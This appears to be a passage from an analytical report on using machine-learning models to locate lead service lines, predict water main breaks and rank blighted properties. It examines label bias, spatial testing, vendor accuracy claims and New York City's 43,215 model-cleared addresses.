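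PWSA tried to fill the gaps by photographing pipes through the curb box. *A Machine Learning Approach to Identity Houses with High Lead Tap Water* (Hajiseyedjavadi, Blackhurst and Karimi, 2020) reports that inspectors attempted this at about 17,500 locations in 2017 and 2018 but identified the material at only 5,600. At most of the others, they couldn't find or reach the box, or couldn't tell what the pipe was made of.

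Even a completed inspection could be wrong. When PWSA compared the photographs with excavations, it found that inspectors had correctly identified 97% of the lead lines but only 72% of the others. If half the lines in an area are lead, about 22% of the lines that inspectors label as lead will be something else. A model trained on those labels learns the mistakes too, and testing it on similar labels won't reveal them.

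Without filling in the gaps, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues could have scored fewer than 8% of PWSA's customers, so they estimated missing construction years and pipe materials from nearby properties, giving more weight to closer ones. This works well for construction years, because houses on the same street tend to be of similar age. Moran's I, which is near 0 when neighbours are no more alike than chance and approaches 1 when they are very alike, was 0.667 for construction year but only about 0.12 for pipe material. Builders may have laid the original pipes street by street, but owners and crews have since replaced them a few at a time, and the inspection errors add more noise. A pipe material estimated from nearby properties is therefore a rough guess, though it looks like any other entry in the finished table.

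Construction years aren't always reliable either. In the New York tax data that Sohail used, 45% of addresses had a year ending in zero and 71% had a year divisible by five. If the years were exact, the shares would be nearer 10% and 20%, so assessors must often have estimated. An error of five years makes little difference for a house from 1900 but could put one from the 1960s on the wrong side of the city's 1961 lead ban.

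EPA (2025) describes predictive modelling as a complementary tool for finding lead lines and has been looking for communities to help it develop methods that suit their needs.

### Lead in the pipe and lead in the water

The model that Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues built in Pittsburgh predicted which homes would have at least 15 parts per billion (the federal action level) of lead in their tap water, rather than what their pipes were made of. About 8.6% of the water samples reached that level. The best of six methods, gradient-boosted trees, had an AUC of 0.716.

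Pipe material and lead in the water are related, but a model can predict one well and the other poorly. A lead pipe may release very little lead if the water contains a chemical that limits corrosion, and a home with a copper service line may still have lead in its water from indoor plumbing. *Assessment of Lead in Drinking Water from Multiple Drinking Water Sampling Programs* found that after PWSA began adding orthophosphate, a corrosion inhibitor, 57% of homes had lead levels below the detection limit and 83% had levels below 5 parts per billion. A model trained on earlier samples would now overestimate lead at the tap, even if nobody had replaced any pipes.

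PWSA's press release doesn't clearly separate predicting lead in tap water from predicting lead pipes. In it, McLaughlin describes a model that estimates the chance of a lead service line, with curb-box inspections and tap-water tests as its most useful inputs, and presents the 2020 paper as the full study. But the paper's model predicts the tap-water result, so that result can't have been an input. The researchers planned to model the pipes next, and the release may describe that later work. If so, the AUC of 0.716 doesn't measure how well PWSA can find lead pipes.

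The claim about the inputs is plausible in any case, because a photograph of the pipe, or a measurement of the water that has just run through it, gives much more direct evidence of a defect than a tax assessment does. Camera inspections were also among the strongest predictors in the tap-water model, along with old pipe records, location and construction year.

### Why checked homes can mislead

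Selection bias in labels can make a model's predictions badly wrong even when every record is accurate. Suppose 400 of 1,000 old houses have lead lines. Officials dig at 200 houses, chosen because their water tests showed high lead levels, and find lead lines at 160. If the model's data leaves out the water tests, the model learns that an old house has an 80% chance of having a lead line. It would then predict lead lines at 640 of the remaining 800 houses, when only 240, or 30%, have them.

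Testing the model on held-back data wouldn't reveal the error, because the held-back houses would come from the same 200. About 80% of them would have lead, as the model predicted. Adding water test results to the data would help only if crews also dug at some houses without a high result. Otherwise the model would have no examples of the houses it now has to score.

A model can safely learn from checked homes if, among homes with the same recorded data, whether a home was checked did not depend on its pipe. Sohail has to assume this to estimate lead rates for New York, and warns that the assumption probably makes the estimates too high. Utilities tend to send crews where something already looks wrong, and what the staff noticed may not be in the data.

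A utility can measure some of the difference between checked and unchecked homes by training a second model to tell the two groups apart. An AUC near 0.5 would mean that the groups look alike. When Sohail tried this on New York addresses that crews had checked and addresses that the city had left to a predictive model, the AUC was 0.753, so the groups clearly differed. Even an AUC near 0.5 would have been only partly reassuring, because the test can't detect differences that nobody recorded.

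Pittsburgh's tap-water data had a different selection problem. Many of the samples came from customers who had asked for a free test, and those customers may have had more reason to worry than others. The researchers had usable results for 4,981 homes and used them to make predictions for more than 60,000 customers. When a home had several samples, they kept the highest result, which is cautious for health but makes homes with repeated tests look worse. If each sample had an independent 8% chance of exceeding the limit, a home with three samples would have a 22% chance of being recorded as over the limit.

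The best remedy for unreliable records is to check a random sample of homes. In guidelines published with BlueConduit, the association of state drinking-water regulators (ASDWA, 2020) calls for a representative random sample and a test of accuracy on held-out homes. It also tells utilities not to accept every historical record as true. About 400 lines are enough to estimate the citywide share of lead lines to within five percentage points, provided that crews can identify nearly all of them. Training a detailed model takes many more, but 400 would show whether the model's citywide total was badly wrong.

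### Keeping neighbours out of the test

Suppose a builder connected 40 houses on one street with lead pipe in 1925. A random split that holds back a quarter of the data puts about 30 of them in the training set and 10 in the test set. The model can get those 10 right by learning that this street has lead, which raises its test score without improving its predictions for streets where nobody has dug.

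Spatial cross-validation prevents this by holding out one whole area of the map at a time. The test homes then have few close neighbours in the training data, apart from those just across a boundary.

Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues ran both the ordinary and the spatial test in Pittsburgh, using ten geographic clusters for the spatial one. Their best model had an AUC of 0.744 in the ordinary test and 0.716 in the spatial test. A support vector machine and a random forest almost tied in the ordinary test, at 0.730 and 0.733, but in the spatial test the support vector machine fell to 0.667 and the random forest only to 0.714. A utility that relied on the ordinary test could have chosen a model that did much worse away from the streets it was trained on. Even the 0.716 may be slightly too high, because the team used the same spatial test to choose the model's settings.

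Sohail tested how the size of the held-out areas affects the score in New York City, using a deliberately basic model: boosted trees with only coordinates and building type as inputs. The model learned from 165,063 physically verified addresses, of which 9.2% had lead on the public side.

| Areas held out together | Number of areas | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km blocks | 822 | 0.736 |
| 2 km blocks | 249 | 0.727 |
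| ZIP codes | 200 | 0.720 |
| 5 km blocks | 61 | 0.639 |
| 10 km blocks | 21 | 0.645 |

With small blocks, many test addresses are still a short walk from a training address, so their coordinates are informative. Most of this benefit disappears with 5 km blocks. Larger blocks are also fewer, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of block size, and Sohail treats the results as a range of 0.64 to 0.74.

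The relevant end of the range depends on how a utility will use the scores. If it is filling in gaps between homes it has already checked, the model will have data from nearby homes, so a test with small blocks is fair. Larger blocks are a better guide for scoring a district where nobody has dug.

Sohail then added construction year and building form from the city's free property data. With whole ZIP codes held out, the AUC rose from 0.720 to 0.755. This gain is modest given that age is the most obvious clue, although location and building type already contain some information about it. A utility with good work orders and permit records should be able to do better. However, adding the ZIP code itself as an input cut the AUC to 0.638 in the same test, because the trees learned about ZIP codes that never appeared in the held-out area.

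### Accuracy claims of 80% and 99%

Commercial claims are often hard to compare with these results because they use different measures. *Machine learning and other verification methods*, from the engineering consultancy CDM Smith, gives 80% or higher as an achievable accuracy for service-line models. Among New York's verified addresses, a model that classified every line as lead-free would be 91% accurate but would find no lead. An accuracy of 80% could therefore be excellent in one city and very poor in another, depending on how common lead lines are.

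A very high score needs to be interpreted just as carefully. *Identifying Lead Service Lines Using Data Mining Techniques* (Abuawad, Azarian and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 score of 99% for Aurora, Illinois, in two of three scenarios. F1 combines the hit rate and recall, and is high only when both are high. But if 98% of the test lines were lead, flagging every line would also give an F1 of 99%. The model, k-nearest neighbours, bases each prediction on the most similar homes in its training data. The most similar home is often next door, so before relying on the method, another town would want to see how accurate it is in neighbourhoods outside the training data.

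Sohail found published accuracy figures from about 73% to 99.9%, but the studies did not all test their models on the same homes. The highest figure came from a study of physical sensing that used synthetic data. Sohail knew of no independent audit of the commercial models that utilities have bought to comply with the recent federal rules. Vendors may have better data, so the independent results from New York and Pittsburgh don't show that the commercial models are bad. But those results make near-perfect accuracy from ordinary property records hard to believe without a spatial test.

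### Water mains and their repair history

Water mains, the larger pipes that run under the street, are easier to predict because their failures are usually obvious. When a main breaks, water comes up through the road, a crew repairs the pipe and the utility files a work order. Over the years, these work orders form a record of failures across the whole network, including on pipes that nobody suspected. A lead service line can deliver water for a century without a failure that would add it to such a record.

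Syracuse, New York, has about 200 water main breaks a year. *Using Machine Learning to Assess the Risk of and Prevent Water Main Breaks* (Kumar, Rizvi and colleagues, 2018) ranked the city's 5,263 blocks by their chance of a break within three years. The city could afford to replace the mains on about 52 blocks in that time, so the team judged each method by the 52 blocks it ranked highest. The team trained the models on earlier years and tested them on later ones, just as the city would use past records to predict future breaks.

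| Method of choosing 52 blocks | Share with a break within three years |
|---|---|
| At random | 8% |
| Oldest pipes | 10% |
| Logistic regression | 58% |
| Most past breaks | 48% |
| Boosted trees | 62% |

Choosing the oldest pipes was barely better than choosing at random. Counting past breaks identified about 25 of the blocks that would break, and the full model identified 32, a worthwhile gain. Most of the improvement over guessing therefore came from the repair history, which has no equivalent for lead pipes.

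The other records in Syracuse were no better than Flint's. The city's digital map gave the age, diameter and material for only 2% of the mains, so an intern copied details from hand-drawn field notebooks, and the team estimated each pipe's installation date from tax records. The team assumed that pipes from before 1920 were cast iron and pipes from after 1960 were ductile iron. They were surprised that material mattered little, but a material inferred from the date can't add much to a model that already has the date.

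Kumar and colleagues also ran a field trial, which is rarer than a test on old data. They scored every block using data up to the end of 2015. By the end of 2017 there had been 33 breaks on the 52 riskiest blocks, an encouraging result two years into a three-year forecast. Some mains break repeatedly, though, so fewer than 33 blocks may have had breaks. The city also used the scores to place leak sensors, which may have revealed more problems on those blocks, and it replaced some risky mains, which would have prevented breaks. The trial didn't follow a second list based on past breaks alone, so it can't confirm the model's advantage over that simpler method.

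A broader test suggests that the results can carry over to other places. Laven's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Practical Application of Machine Learning to Water Pipe Failure Prediction*, used more than 10 million yearly records of individual pipes from four countries. Laven left out one utility at a time and predicted its failures using only earlier data from the others. The AUC was still above 0.85, and the riskiest 10% had more than half of the failures. Break rates peaked when pipes were about 40 years old and then fell for several decades, which may help explain why the oldest pipes were a poor choice in Syracuse.

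Vendors report even better results. *Fukuyama City*, a Water Online case study supplied by the software company Fracta, describes a test in a Japanese city with 135,176 pipe segments. The waterworks ranked every segment before the test year began, then recorded 135 verified leaks, 90% of them on segments ranked in the top 10%. The test design is sound because the ranking came before the leaks, and 135 leaks are enough to rule out luck as the main explanation.

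By contrast, *Utilizing machine learning to prevent water main breaks by understanding pipeline failure* (2020), a study of more than 40 suburbs in Victoria, Australia, found that inspecting 10% of the pipe length would catch 20% to 40% of failures. The gap is smaller than it looks because Fukuyama counted segments and the Australian team counted length. Laven found that length was a significant predictor of breaks, and longer segments have more pipe that can fail, so the riskiest 10% of segments may contain much more than 10% of the pipe. The networks and types of failure also differ, so the figures can't show whether the vendor's model is better.

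Even if the 90% figure is exactly right, very few of the flagged segments leaked. The top 10% contained about 13,500 segments, and 90% of 135 leaks is about 122, so at most 0.9% of the flagged segments leaked that year. That is still about nine times the network average, which makes the list useful for deciding where to send a leak-survey team first. Replacing every flagged segment, however, would mean digging up more than 13,000 that didn't leak that year.

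## What happens when a model is used to declare pipes lead-free?

When a utility uses a model to declare pipes lead-free, it takes those homes off the list of homes to visit. Any lead pipes the model missed then stay hidden, and the modellers get no new checked examples from the homes taken off the list, where they need them most. If the utility uses the same model only to rank pipes by risk, every home stays on the list, and even one with a wrongly low score eventually gets a visit if the money lasts.

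Other work may still expose a wrongly cleared pipe, for example when a utility replaces a water main and has to reconnect each house, but this happens slowly. The *New York City Lead Service Line Replacement Plan* (2025), from the city's Department of Environmental Protection, gives two estimates, 5,800 and 13,800, of how many lead lines crews could replace during main work over ten years. The city has about 121,100 lead or hazardous galvanised lines, so a decade of main work would reach between about 5% and 11% of them.

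Clearing also needs a cut-off, whereas ranking needs only an order. Suppose a utility has 1,000 unknown lines and a perfectly calibrated model:

| Predicted chance of lead | Lines | Lead lines among them |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 |
| 10% | 300 | 30 |
| 1% | 600 | 6 |

If the utility ranks the lines, crews start with the 100 at the top. If it records the more likely answer for each line, it declares the other 900 lead-free. It will be right about 96% of those, but the 36 lead lines it misses are more than a third of all the lead lines in the example. If it cleared only lines with less than a 5% predicted chance of being lead, it would clear 600 and miss six.

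Vendors therefore offer a middle category, "unknown", and lines placed in it stay in the queue. BlueConduit (2025) describes sorting predictions into lead, unknown and non-lead, with cut-offs that depend on state guidance, the model's measured performance and the utility's tolerance for risk.

Using a cut-off to declare pipes lead-free is reliable only if the low probabilities are accurate enough. In Flint, the low scores overstated the chance of lead, so clearing pipes would have been safer than the scores suggested. Scores that understated the chance of lead would hardly affect a ranking if the order stayed the same, but they would put some lead pipes below the cut-off, where they would be declared lead-free.

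### New York's conditions for using a model

New York State publishes the method each utility used to determine the pipe material at each address, so outsiders can identify the lines that utilities classified with a model. The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Drawing the Line* (2026) reports that the status of more than 800,000 service lines in the state remained unknown in the data published through July 2026.

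New York State law accepts predictive modelling as a way to identify pipes. *N.Y. Public Health Law Section 1114-B* requires utilities to report how many public portions and how many customer portions of pipes they identified by each method, and it lists modelling alongside excavation and field inspection.

In the August 2025 version of its guidance, the state health department also asks a utility that relies on a model for a confidence interval (a range showing how uncertain the results are) and a plan to verify the results. The guidance specifies which values a utility may enter on the state's form. These include named metals, three values for unknown lines, such as "Unknown but could be lead", and "Known Other".

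Known Other means the line is known not to be lead. A utility may use this label without knowing the metal if its records show construction after the 1986 federal ban. Under the guidance, a utility without such records should verify the pipe physically.

### Screening the state's inventory

In August 2026, Sohail audited the model-based entries that utilities filed in this inventory. The audit does not measure any model's accuracy, because that would require lines with both a prediction and a physical check. Only 66 addresses in the state have both, and only one of those is in New York City.

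Sohail instead screened the entries in two stages. The first stage picked out places where every model-based entry had the same value. Identical values can be correct, since a suburb built in the 1990s should have no lead lines, so the second stage compared the entries with what the utility's crews found when they looked at pipes in the same place.

The more often crews find lead, the stronger the evidence that a model is wrong to classify every similar home as non-lead. Suppose a utility has used a model to classify 100 homes as non-lead, and they resemble the homes its crews have checked. If the crews found lead at 9% of the homes they checked, the chance that none of the 100 has lead is less than one in 10,000. If they found it at 1%, the chance is about 37%, so it would not be surprising if all 100 were non-lead.

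The screen covered all 153 localities where utilities had classified at least 100 addresses by model. In 75 of them, or 49%, every model-based entry was the same. Those 75 localities contain 125,990 addresses, or 57% of those screened.

For 68 of the 75 places, the crews' findings either agreed with the entries or were too few for a test. Sohail rightly doesn't treat these as suspicious, although the places with too few checks remain untested. In the other seven, crews had found materials that contradicted the uniform entries. Five of these are the boroughs of New York City, which file as one water system. The other two are East Rochester, a village where crews had excavated 557 lines, and Troy, where the conflict is weak enough to be due to chance.

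The seven contradicted localities represent only three water systems, one of which is doubtful. The 49% figure needs similar care because it counts localities rather than utilities. Eighteen of the place names in the file are around Buffalo and probably reflect a single utility relationship.

### New York City's 43,215 cleared addresses

New York City is by far the largest case. It cites a predictive model as the basis for its entries at 43,215 addresses, all of which it lists as "Known Other."

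| Basis for the entry | Addresses | Recorded as lead | Range across construction eras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old records | 532,906 | 19.8% | 4.3% to 31.9% |
| Physical verification | 165,063 | 9.2% | 1.5% to 14.5% |
| Predictive model | 43,215 | 0% | 0% |

Sohail points out that old records also involve no site visit, yet they identify the most lead. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the old records may well overstate the amount of lead. NYC DEP found during its replacement programme that many suspected lead lines were not lead. Physical verification is a better comparison, and the model-based entries still stand out against it, since crews and inspectors found some lead in buildings of every era.

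The city does record doubt elsewhere, listing 121,779 addresses as Unknown, including 1,880 where crews had already dug. Utilities in the rest of the state used models for 176,888 addresses and entered lead or "Unknown but could be lead" for 12.21% of them. Those places have different housing, so this doesn't show what New York City's rate should have been, but it does show that utilities can record doubt in model-based entries.

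The hardest entries in the file to explain are the 7,782 cleared addresses in buildings from before 1940: 2,679 in Brooklyn, 1,991 in Manhattan, 1,572 in Queens, 861 in the Bronx and 679 on Staten Island. New York City allowed lead service lines until 1961, and the state's grant programme uses the number of pre-1939 homes as a proxy for lead risk. None of the 7,782 entries includes a date of installation or replacement. The city may hold records it didn't file, but nothing in the published inventory meets the condition for listing a line as Known Other without knowing its metal.

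Crews and inspectors had checked 98,749 other addresses in pre-1940 buildings and found lead at 12.93% of them. At that rate, about 1,000 of the 7,782 would have lead lines.

### Estimating the missed lead lines

Sohail estimated that the whole cleared group had about 1,150 to 1,450 lead lines, or roughly 3% of the addresses. The estimate is based on the lead rate at verified addresses that resemble the cleared ones.

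The estimated number of lead lines depends heavily on how similar buildings are chosen. Applying the citywide verified rate of 9.2% would give nearly 4,000, but the cleared buildings are much newer, with a median construction year of 1984, compared with 1930 for the verified ones. Five methods that ignore construction era and rely on features such as location and building type give estimates of 1,640 to 2,775. Six methods that include era give 1,152 to 1,461.

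Sohail summarises this as era accounting for about a third of the gap between the cleared addresses and the verified ones. (The bottom of the range falls by 30% and the top by 47%.) Era can't account for the rest, because even the newest buildings have a verified lead rate above zero. Several other choices move the estimate:

| How the estimate is made | Lead lines among the 43,215 |
|---|---|
| Ignoring construction era | 1,640–2,775 |
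| Including era (the main estimate) | 1,152–1,461 |
| Dropping two methods that couldn't score every kind of address well | 1,181–1,461 |
| Giving post-2000 buildings the lower rate of 1980–2000 buildings | about 1,140–1,300 |
| Counting only excavations as physical verification | about 850–1,325 |

The ranges show how much the six methods' estimates differ and are not confidence intervals. The agreement among the methods isn't strong confirmation either, because they all use the same data and all assume that, among similar addresses, which ones were checked didn't depend on the pipe's material.

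That assumption tends to inflate the estimate, and not only because crews visited suspicious homes. If the city's model had any skill, it would have picked out the safer homes within each group, and these would have a lower lead rate than their neighbours. The department plans to include old material records and pipe diameter in its model, neither of which Sohail had for this comparison.

Diameter could matter a lot in predicting which pipes are lead. NYC DEP explains that manufacturers generally made lead service lines no wider than two inches, so they are mostly found in buildings with fewer than six homes. A large Manhattan apartment block from 1925 may need a pipe too wide to be lead, and a model could safely declare that pipe lead-free despite the building's age. Sohail's results offer a partial check. Matching addresses by borough and era gives 1,461 lead lines, and adding building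 type lowers that only to 1,379. Building type is a rough substitute for diameter, so diameter's true effect could be larger.

Even so, the file is right only if all 43,215 pipes are free of lead. A model with better records might reduce the number of missed lead lines to a few hundred. Reducing it to zero would take near-perfect records, and the city's experience with suspected lead lines suggests it doesn't have them.

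A household whose pipe is wrongly declared lead-free loses its place in the replacement queue and isn't due the yearly notice. The city sent about 250,000 of these notices in autumn 2024. The household could also miss an offer of free replacement. NYC DEP's *Mayor Mamdani, Governor Hochul Announce Free Lead Pipe Replacement Program* (2026) puts the saving at more than $10,000 for each of over 900 homeowners in the Bronx and Queens, with Brooklyn to follow in 2027.

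The immediate danger to health is smaller than in Flint because the city treats its water with orthophosphate. Nearly 70% of the homes tested through its programmes had no detectable lead. However, the department warns that reconnecting a lead line to a new main can damage the protective coating inside the pipe, and a household that believes its line is lead-free has less reason to take precautions.

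### Results copied from one side to the other

Sohail also compared the August 2026 inventory with an archived copy from June 2025. The older file shows that the city filled in its entries for the public side of the pipes by copying a model's predictions for the customer side.

In New York City, property owners own the service line all the way to the main, but NYC DEP says that some lines combine several materials. The city also allowed patch repairs to lead lines until 2009. A line can therefore have a copper section near the house and a lead section under the street. Mixed lines were common in Flint too.

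Copying would be reasonable if the model had predicted the material of the whole line and the city had entered that result in two columns. The public file doesn't show whether this happened. If the prediction covered only the customer's section, the city has no model result for the public side, where Sohail estimates the missed lead to be.

### How a file can end up with no lead in it

The simplest explanation is that the model gave low chances of lead and the city treated them as proof that there was none. This could have happened even with an accurate model. If the model had correctly given each of the 43,215 addresses a 3% chance of lead, and the city had recorded the more likely answer, "not lead", every time, the file would look the same as it does now but about 1,300 of the lines in it would be lead. A correct 13% chance for the pre-1940 buildings would have been lost from the file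 in the same way. Sohail recommends that utilities record the model's uncertainty along with its answer, which would make this kind of loss visible.

A more innocent possibility is that the city sorted the addresses before filing them. It may have scored something like 165,000 unknown lines, cleared the safest quarter, and either sent crews to the others or left them as Unknown. The model-based entries would then all be non-lead by design, so their uniformity would not be evidence of error. This fits NYC DEP's description of the model as a tool for unknown lines. But sorting would not easily explain the old buildings, which make up 18% of the cleared group. It would be odd to find so many of them in the safest quarter unless the city had pipe diameters or other good evidence for them.

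The uncertainty may also have been lost during filing. A model may have produced a probability, or a category such as "possibly lead", and a spreadsheet or export program may have turned every result into Known Other. The inventory could then be wrong even if the model was excellent. The copied entries make this explanation more plausible because they show that at least one step was mechanical.

The department wrote in its 2025 plan that it "is implementing" a machine-learning model, but the June 2025 inventory already contained entries labelled as model results. Those entries may have come from an early version of the model, a different model, or a simpler rule recorded under the same label.

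The city could settle much of this from its own files. The score for each address and the rule for turning scores into entries would show whether the city used a sensible cut-off. The files might also show that staff applied the label only after confirming the pipe material another way, which would answer most of the criticism. The confidence interval and verification plan that the state asks for would also help. As of early December 2026, neither the city nor the state health department appears to have responded publicly to the audit.

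Whichever explanation is right, digging would show whether the cleared buildings have lead lines, which is what matters to residents. If 12.93% of the cleared pre-1940 buildings have them, a random sample of 50 would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing them all. Checking 50 buildings would cost $125,000 at Flint's price of $2,500 per excavation, though digging in New York is probably more expensive. For the whole cleared group, where the suspected rate is about 3%, 150 random checks would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one lead line. Federal rules will eventually require a similar check, but the city doesn't need to wait for them.

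### Too much lead in Poughkeepsie?

Models can also wrongly classify lead-free pipes as lead. The state inventory lists 5,885 lines in Poughkeepsie, a city in the Hudson Valley, as lead on the basis of a model. Before the city began its inventory study, Mid-Hudson News reported that it had about 5,080 residential lead lines and that replacing them would cost more than $100 million.

The model-based count is 16% higher than the earlier figure. This is only weak evidence of overcounting, because the earlier figure was also an estimate and left out non-residential buildings, and the study may have found previously unknown lead lines. Poughkeepsie also strongly affects the statewide comparison. Its 5,885 lines are more than a quarter of those outside New York City that utilities used a model to record as lead or possibly lead. Excluding them lowers the rate from 12.21% to about 9%.

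If the extra 805 lines are all false alarms, the city's replacement budget is about $16 million too high at the earlier cost per line, and 805 households get letters about lead pipes they don't have. But because those households are still on the replacement list, the first crew to dig at each address will see the copper and correct the record.

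## Can a model rank blighted buildings when the label itself is disputed?

Blight is a legal and social judgement that differs from city to city, whereas digging up a pipe can confirm what it is made of. Two inspectors can agree on every physical defect in a house and still disagree about whether it is blighted.

A model can rank buildings by how closely they resemble ones that somebody has labelled as blighted. How useful that ranking is depends on who chose the labels and why. In Savannah, two models each matched about nine in ten of their own labels, but one flagged more than 60% of the properties that city staff had picked out in a street survey, and the other flagged only about 20%.

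### What the law counts as blight

Savannah's municipal code, as Liang and colleagues summarise it, treats a property as blighted if it meets at least two of these conditions: uninhabitable structures, inadequate utilities, safety hazards, environmental contamination, repeated illegal activity, code violations (breaches of the city's building and upkeep rules) left open for more than a year, and crime or health hazards to nearby properties. Some of these have little to do with the building's state of repair. A solid house could qualify because of repeated drug dealing and a tall-grass violation left open for more than a year. A dangerous porch might not be enough if it is the only problem, because the code requires two conditions.

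Under Michigan's definition, a building counts as blighted if it meets any one of a list of conditions. The list in the Blight Removal Task Force's *What do we know?*, part of a 2014 report on Detroit, includes fire hazards and public nuisances, but two of the conditions concern only who owns the property. A local authority can treat a building as blighted because the government took it for unpaid tax, or because it belongs to a land bank, a public body that takes over abandoned property to sell, repair or demolish it. FOX 2 Detroit's *Detroit Land Bank opening 7,500 properties for purchase* (2026) reports that Mayor Sheffield released holds on 7,500 of the land bank's properties and lots in November 2026. Selling one of these buildings could end its blighted status under the state's definition without any change to the building itself.

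Definitions like these are broad partly because governments use them to acquire property. A finding of blight is often the legal basis for eminent domain, so a longer list of criteria gives a city more power to take property. Critics also say the word stigmatises whole neighbourhoods as well as single buildings, so Liang and colleagues use "VAD" instead.

The new name doesn't settle which buildings to count, because a building can be vacant, abandoned or deteriorated without being all three. A vacant house may be in good repair and for sale, while a family may be living in one that is badly deteriorated. Abandonment depends on the owner's intentions, which no property record shows directly.

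### Detroit's two counts

Detroit's task force was able to find its buildings through a survey, without a model. Over ten weeks in the winter of 2013–14, about 150 residents and volunteer drivers photographed the city's 380,000 parcels and answered set questions about each one. The task force then had to decide which answers counted as blight.

The task force wrote a narrower definition than the state's, based on physical condition: fire damage, serious disrepair, dumping, or a building left open to the weather and trespassers. It found that 40,077 structures met this definition. Another 38,429 had only "blight indicators", such as being unoccupied or owned by a public body or a mortgage company. The task force accepted that some of these might be in fair condition. Yet it added both groups to 6,135 lots with signs of dumping and reported a total of 84,641 blighted structures and lots in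 Detroit.

University of Michigan (2020) repeats an estimate of nearly 80,000 blighted properties in 2014, which appears to include the buildings that only had indicators. The same survey therefore supports a count of about 40,000 or nearly twice that, depending on the definition of blight.

The task force also assumed that 80% to 90% of the buildings with indicators would have to come down, partly after talking to demolition contractors, who stood to gain from a high estimate. This brought the number of candidates for removal to about 72,000, or 92% of the structures in both groups. Between 2014 and 2019, however, the city's programme demolished 19,000 vacant homes and rehabilitated 9,000, so it saved about a third of the homes it dealt with, though these were probably the easiest to save. Even so, a model trained to predict "needs removal" from the task force's categories would have learned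 an assumption about the housing market as if it were a fact about the buildings.

### Six cities, six different scores

Cities have used statistical scores on problem properties for more than twenty years, but the scores estimate different things.

| City | What the score estimated | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | Likely abandonment | Identifying abandoned properties |
| Youngstown | An index of problems such as vacancy and crime | Choosing which properties to demolish first |
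| New Orleans | Whether officials would sell or demolish | Deciding what to do after a ruling against the owner |
| Syracuse | VAD status | Identifying VAD properties |
| Cincinnati | Chance of a code violation | Choosing where to inspect |
| Detroit | How near a neighbourhood was to a "tipping point" | Choosing where to start removing blight |

Philadelphia's system, described by Amy Hillier and colleagues in 2003, applied logistic regression to housing records. Syracuse's, from 2014, used machine learning. Youngstown's index, published in 2016, combined a property's problems into one number. There were no known answers to train it on or check it against, so nobody could measure its accuracy. People could only argue about whether it included the right problems and weighted them sensibly.

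Detroit's tool was also an index. The Blight Removal Task Force's *How does the information guide us?* explains that it combined data on property condition, ownership, the housing market, foreclosures and the number of children to find areas where quick action was most likely to keep a neighbourhood stable. These areas fell between the most stable and the emptiest parts of the city, and contained 22,700 of the roughly 78,000 structures needing attention. Because the index wasn't designed to find the worst buildings, a ruined house on a nearly empty street could rank below a moderately decayed one on a street where most homes were occupied.

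The city had already chosen its first six demolition areas for similar reasons. A funding plan posted by the City of Detroit (2018) describes them as "strategic, strong neighborhoods", selected partly for their marketability. Bridge Michigan showed that they tended to have higher incomes, more homeowners and fewer vacant houses than the rest of the city. Officials argued that clearing blight there would stop more residents from leaving. That may be a good reason to start there, but it is a policy about where demolition does the most good, and a more accurate measure of blight wouldn't show whether that policy was right.

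### New Orleans: predicting the director's decision

New Orleans used its score late in the process, after an owner had failed to fix a property and lost a hearing. The city could then demolish the building or sell it through foreclosure. One experienced director made these decisions and had a backlog of more than 1,500 properties.

Data-Smart City Solutions' *New Orleans Brings Data-Driven Tools to Blight Remediation* describes how the city's performance office built a Blight Scorecard to speed up decisions on whether to demolish or sell blighted properties. Office staff interviewed colleagues about what mattered in a decision, scored more than 600 test cases by hand on those factors, and fitted a logistic regression to the results. A mid-level supervisor now rates each property, and the tool returns a recommendation between 0 (demolish) and 100 (sell). The director still approves every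 demolition. The new process effectively cleared the backlog of decisions.

The office wanted the director to accept nearly every recommendation, and it planned to adjust the scorecard's weights when the director disagreed. This is a sensible way to share out one person's work, but it can't show whether the decisions are good. If the director chose demolition too often, the adjusted scorecard would recommend it too often, and the two would agree almost perfectly. A better test would be to track the houses the city sold and count how many the new owners repaired. New Orleans doesn't appear to have published such a test, or anything on how long it kept the scorecard.

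Blight also differs from lead pipe in that owners may fix it between the prediction and the inspection. In a separate experiment, New Orleans sent owners a letter about a complaint before the inspection, which raised the share of inspections that found no violation by more than six percentage points. The letters would have lowered the hit rate of any model used to choose those addresses for inspection. A city that warns owners first should therefore count repairs as well as the violations its inspectors find.

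### Cincinnati: predicting code violations

A code violation is a more definite target than blight, since an inspector either finds one or doesn't. Cincinnati inspected about 6,000 of its 150,000 properties a year, mostly in response to complaints. Inspectors had received complaints for only about a quarter of the homes that later became vacant. A University of Chicago team set out to identify the rest early.

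Data Science for Social Good (2015), the fellowship in which the project began, reported the first results. Inspectors were finding violations in 53% of the cases that came from complaints, and using the model to sort the complaints raised the figure to 78%. The team also planned two more models, one to predict how many visits a case would take and one to predict whether the owner would ever comply.

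*Early detection of properties at risk of blight using spatiotemporal data*, the later paper by Blancas Reyes, Helsby and colleagues, reports a lower figure for the harder task of ranking every property in the city. The chosen model had a hit rate of 70% among its top 6,000 properties, compared with 60% for the city's inspections in 2015.

However, the team could count only the flagged properties that inspectors happened to visit during a six-month test period. The city made between 3,200 and 4,000 inspections in such a period. If inspectors had visited flagged properties no more often than others, the 70% would be based on only about 130 to 160 of the 6,000. The real number was probably higher, because the model was trained on inspections and would tend to flag the kinds of places inspectors went.

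Inspectors had never visited 73% of the city's parcels, and complaints prompted most of the inspections they did make, so the 70% mainly describes high-ranked properties that somebody had also complained about. It is decent evidence that the model could sort complaints, but not evidence about high-ranked houses that nobody had reported, the kind the project was meant to find.

The team also wanted to catch decline before it spread, so it checked how many of the flagged properties were in areas with relatively few violations. Only 4.5% of those flagged by the chosen model were, so the model mostly sent inspectors to neighbourhoods the city already knew were in trouble. A version that used only events within 50 metres and three months reached 18.5% in one test period but 2.6% in another.

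An unrepaired violation in Cincinnati can lead to a lawsuit and sometimes jail, and Blancas Reyes and colleagues warned against acting on the scores without checking them in the field. They planned to test the model by sending inspectors to sound-looking houses in run-down areas and to run-down houses in good areas, which would show whether the scores reflected the condition of the building or just the neighbourhood. They don't appear to have published the results, and it is unclear whether inspectors kept using the list.

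Later projects chose similar targets. Betz, Khan and Yuan built a proof of concept for Syracuse that predicted health and safety violations. Data Science for Social Good's *Early warning of blight and structural deterioration risk for neighborhood revitalization*, by another fellowship team, describes a machine-learning system for Baton Rouge, where complaints also drive enforcement.

### How Savannah made its labels

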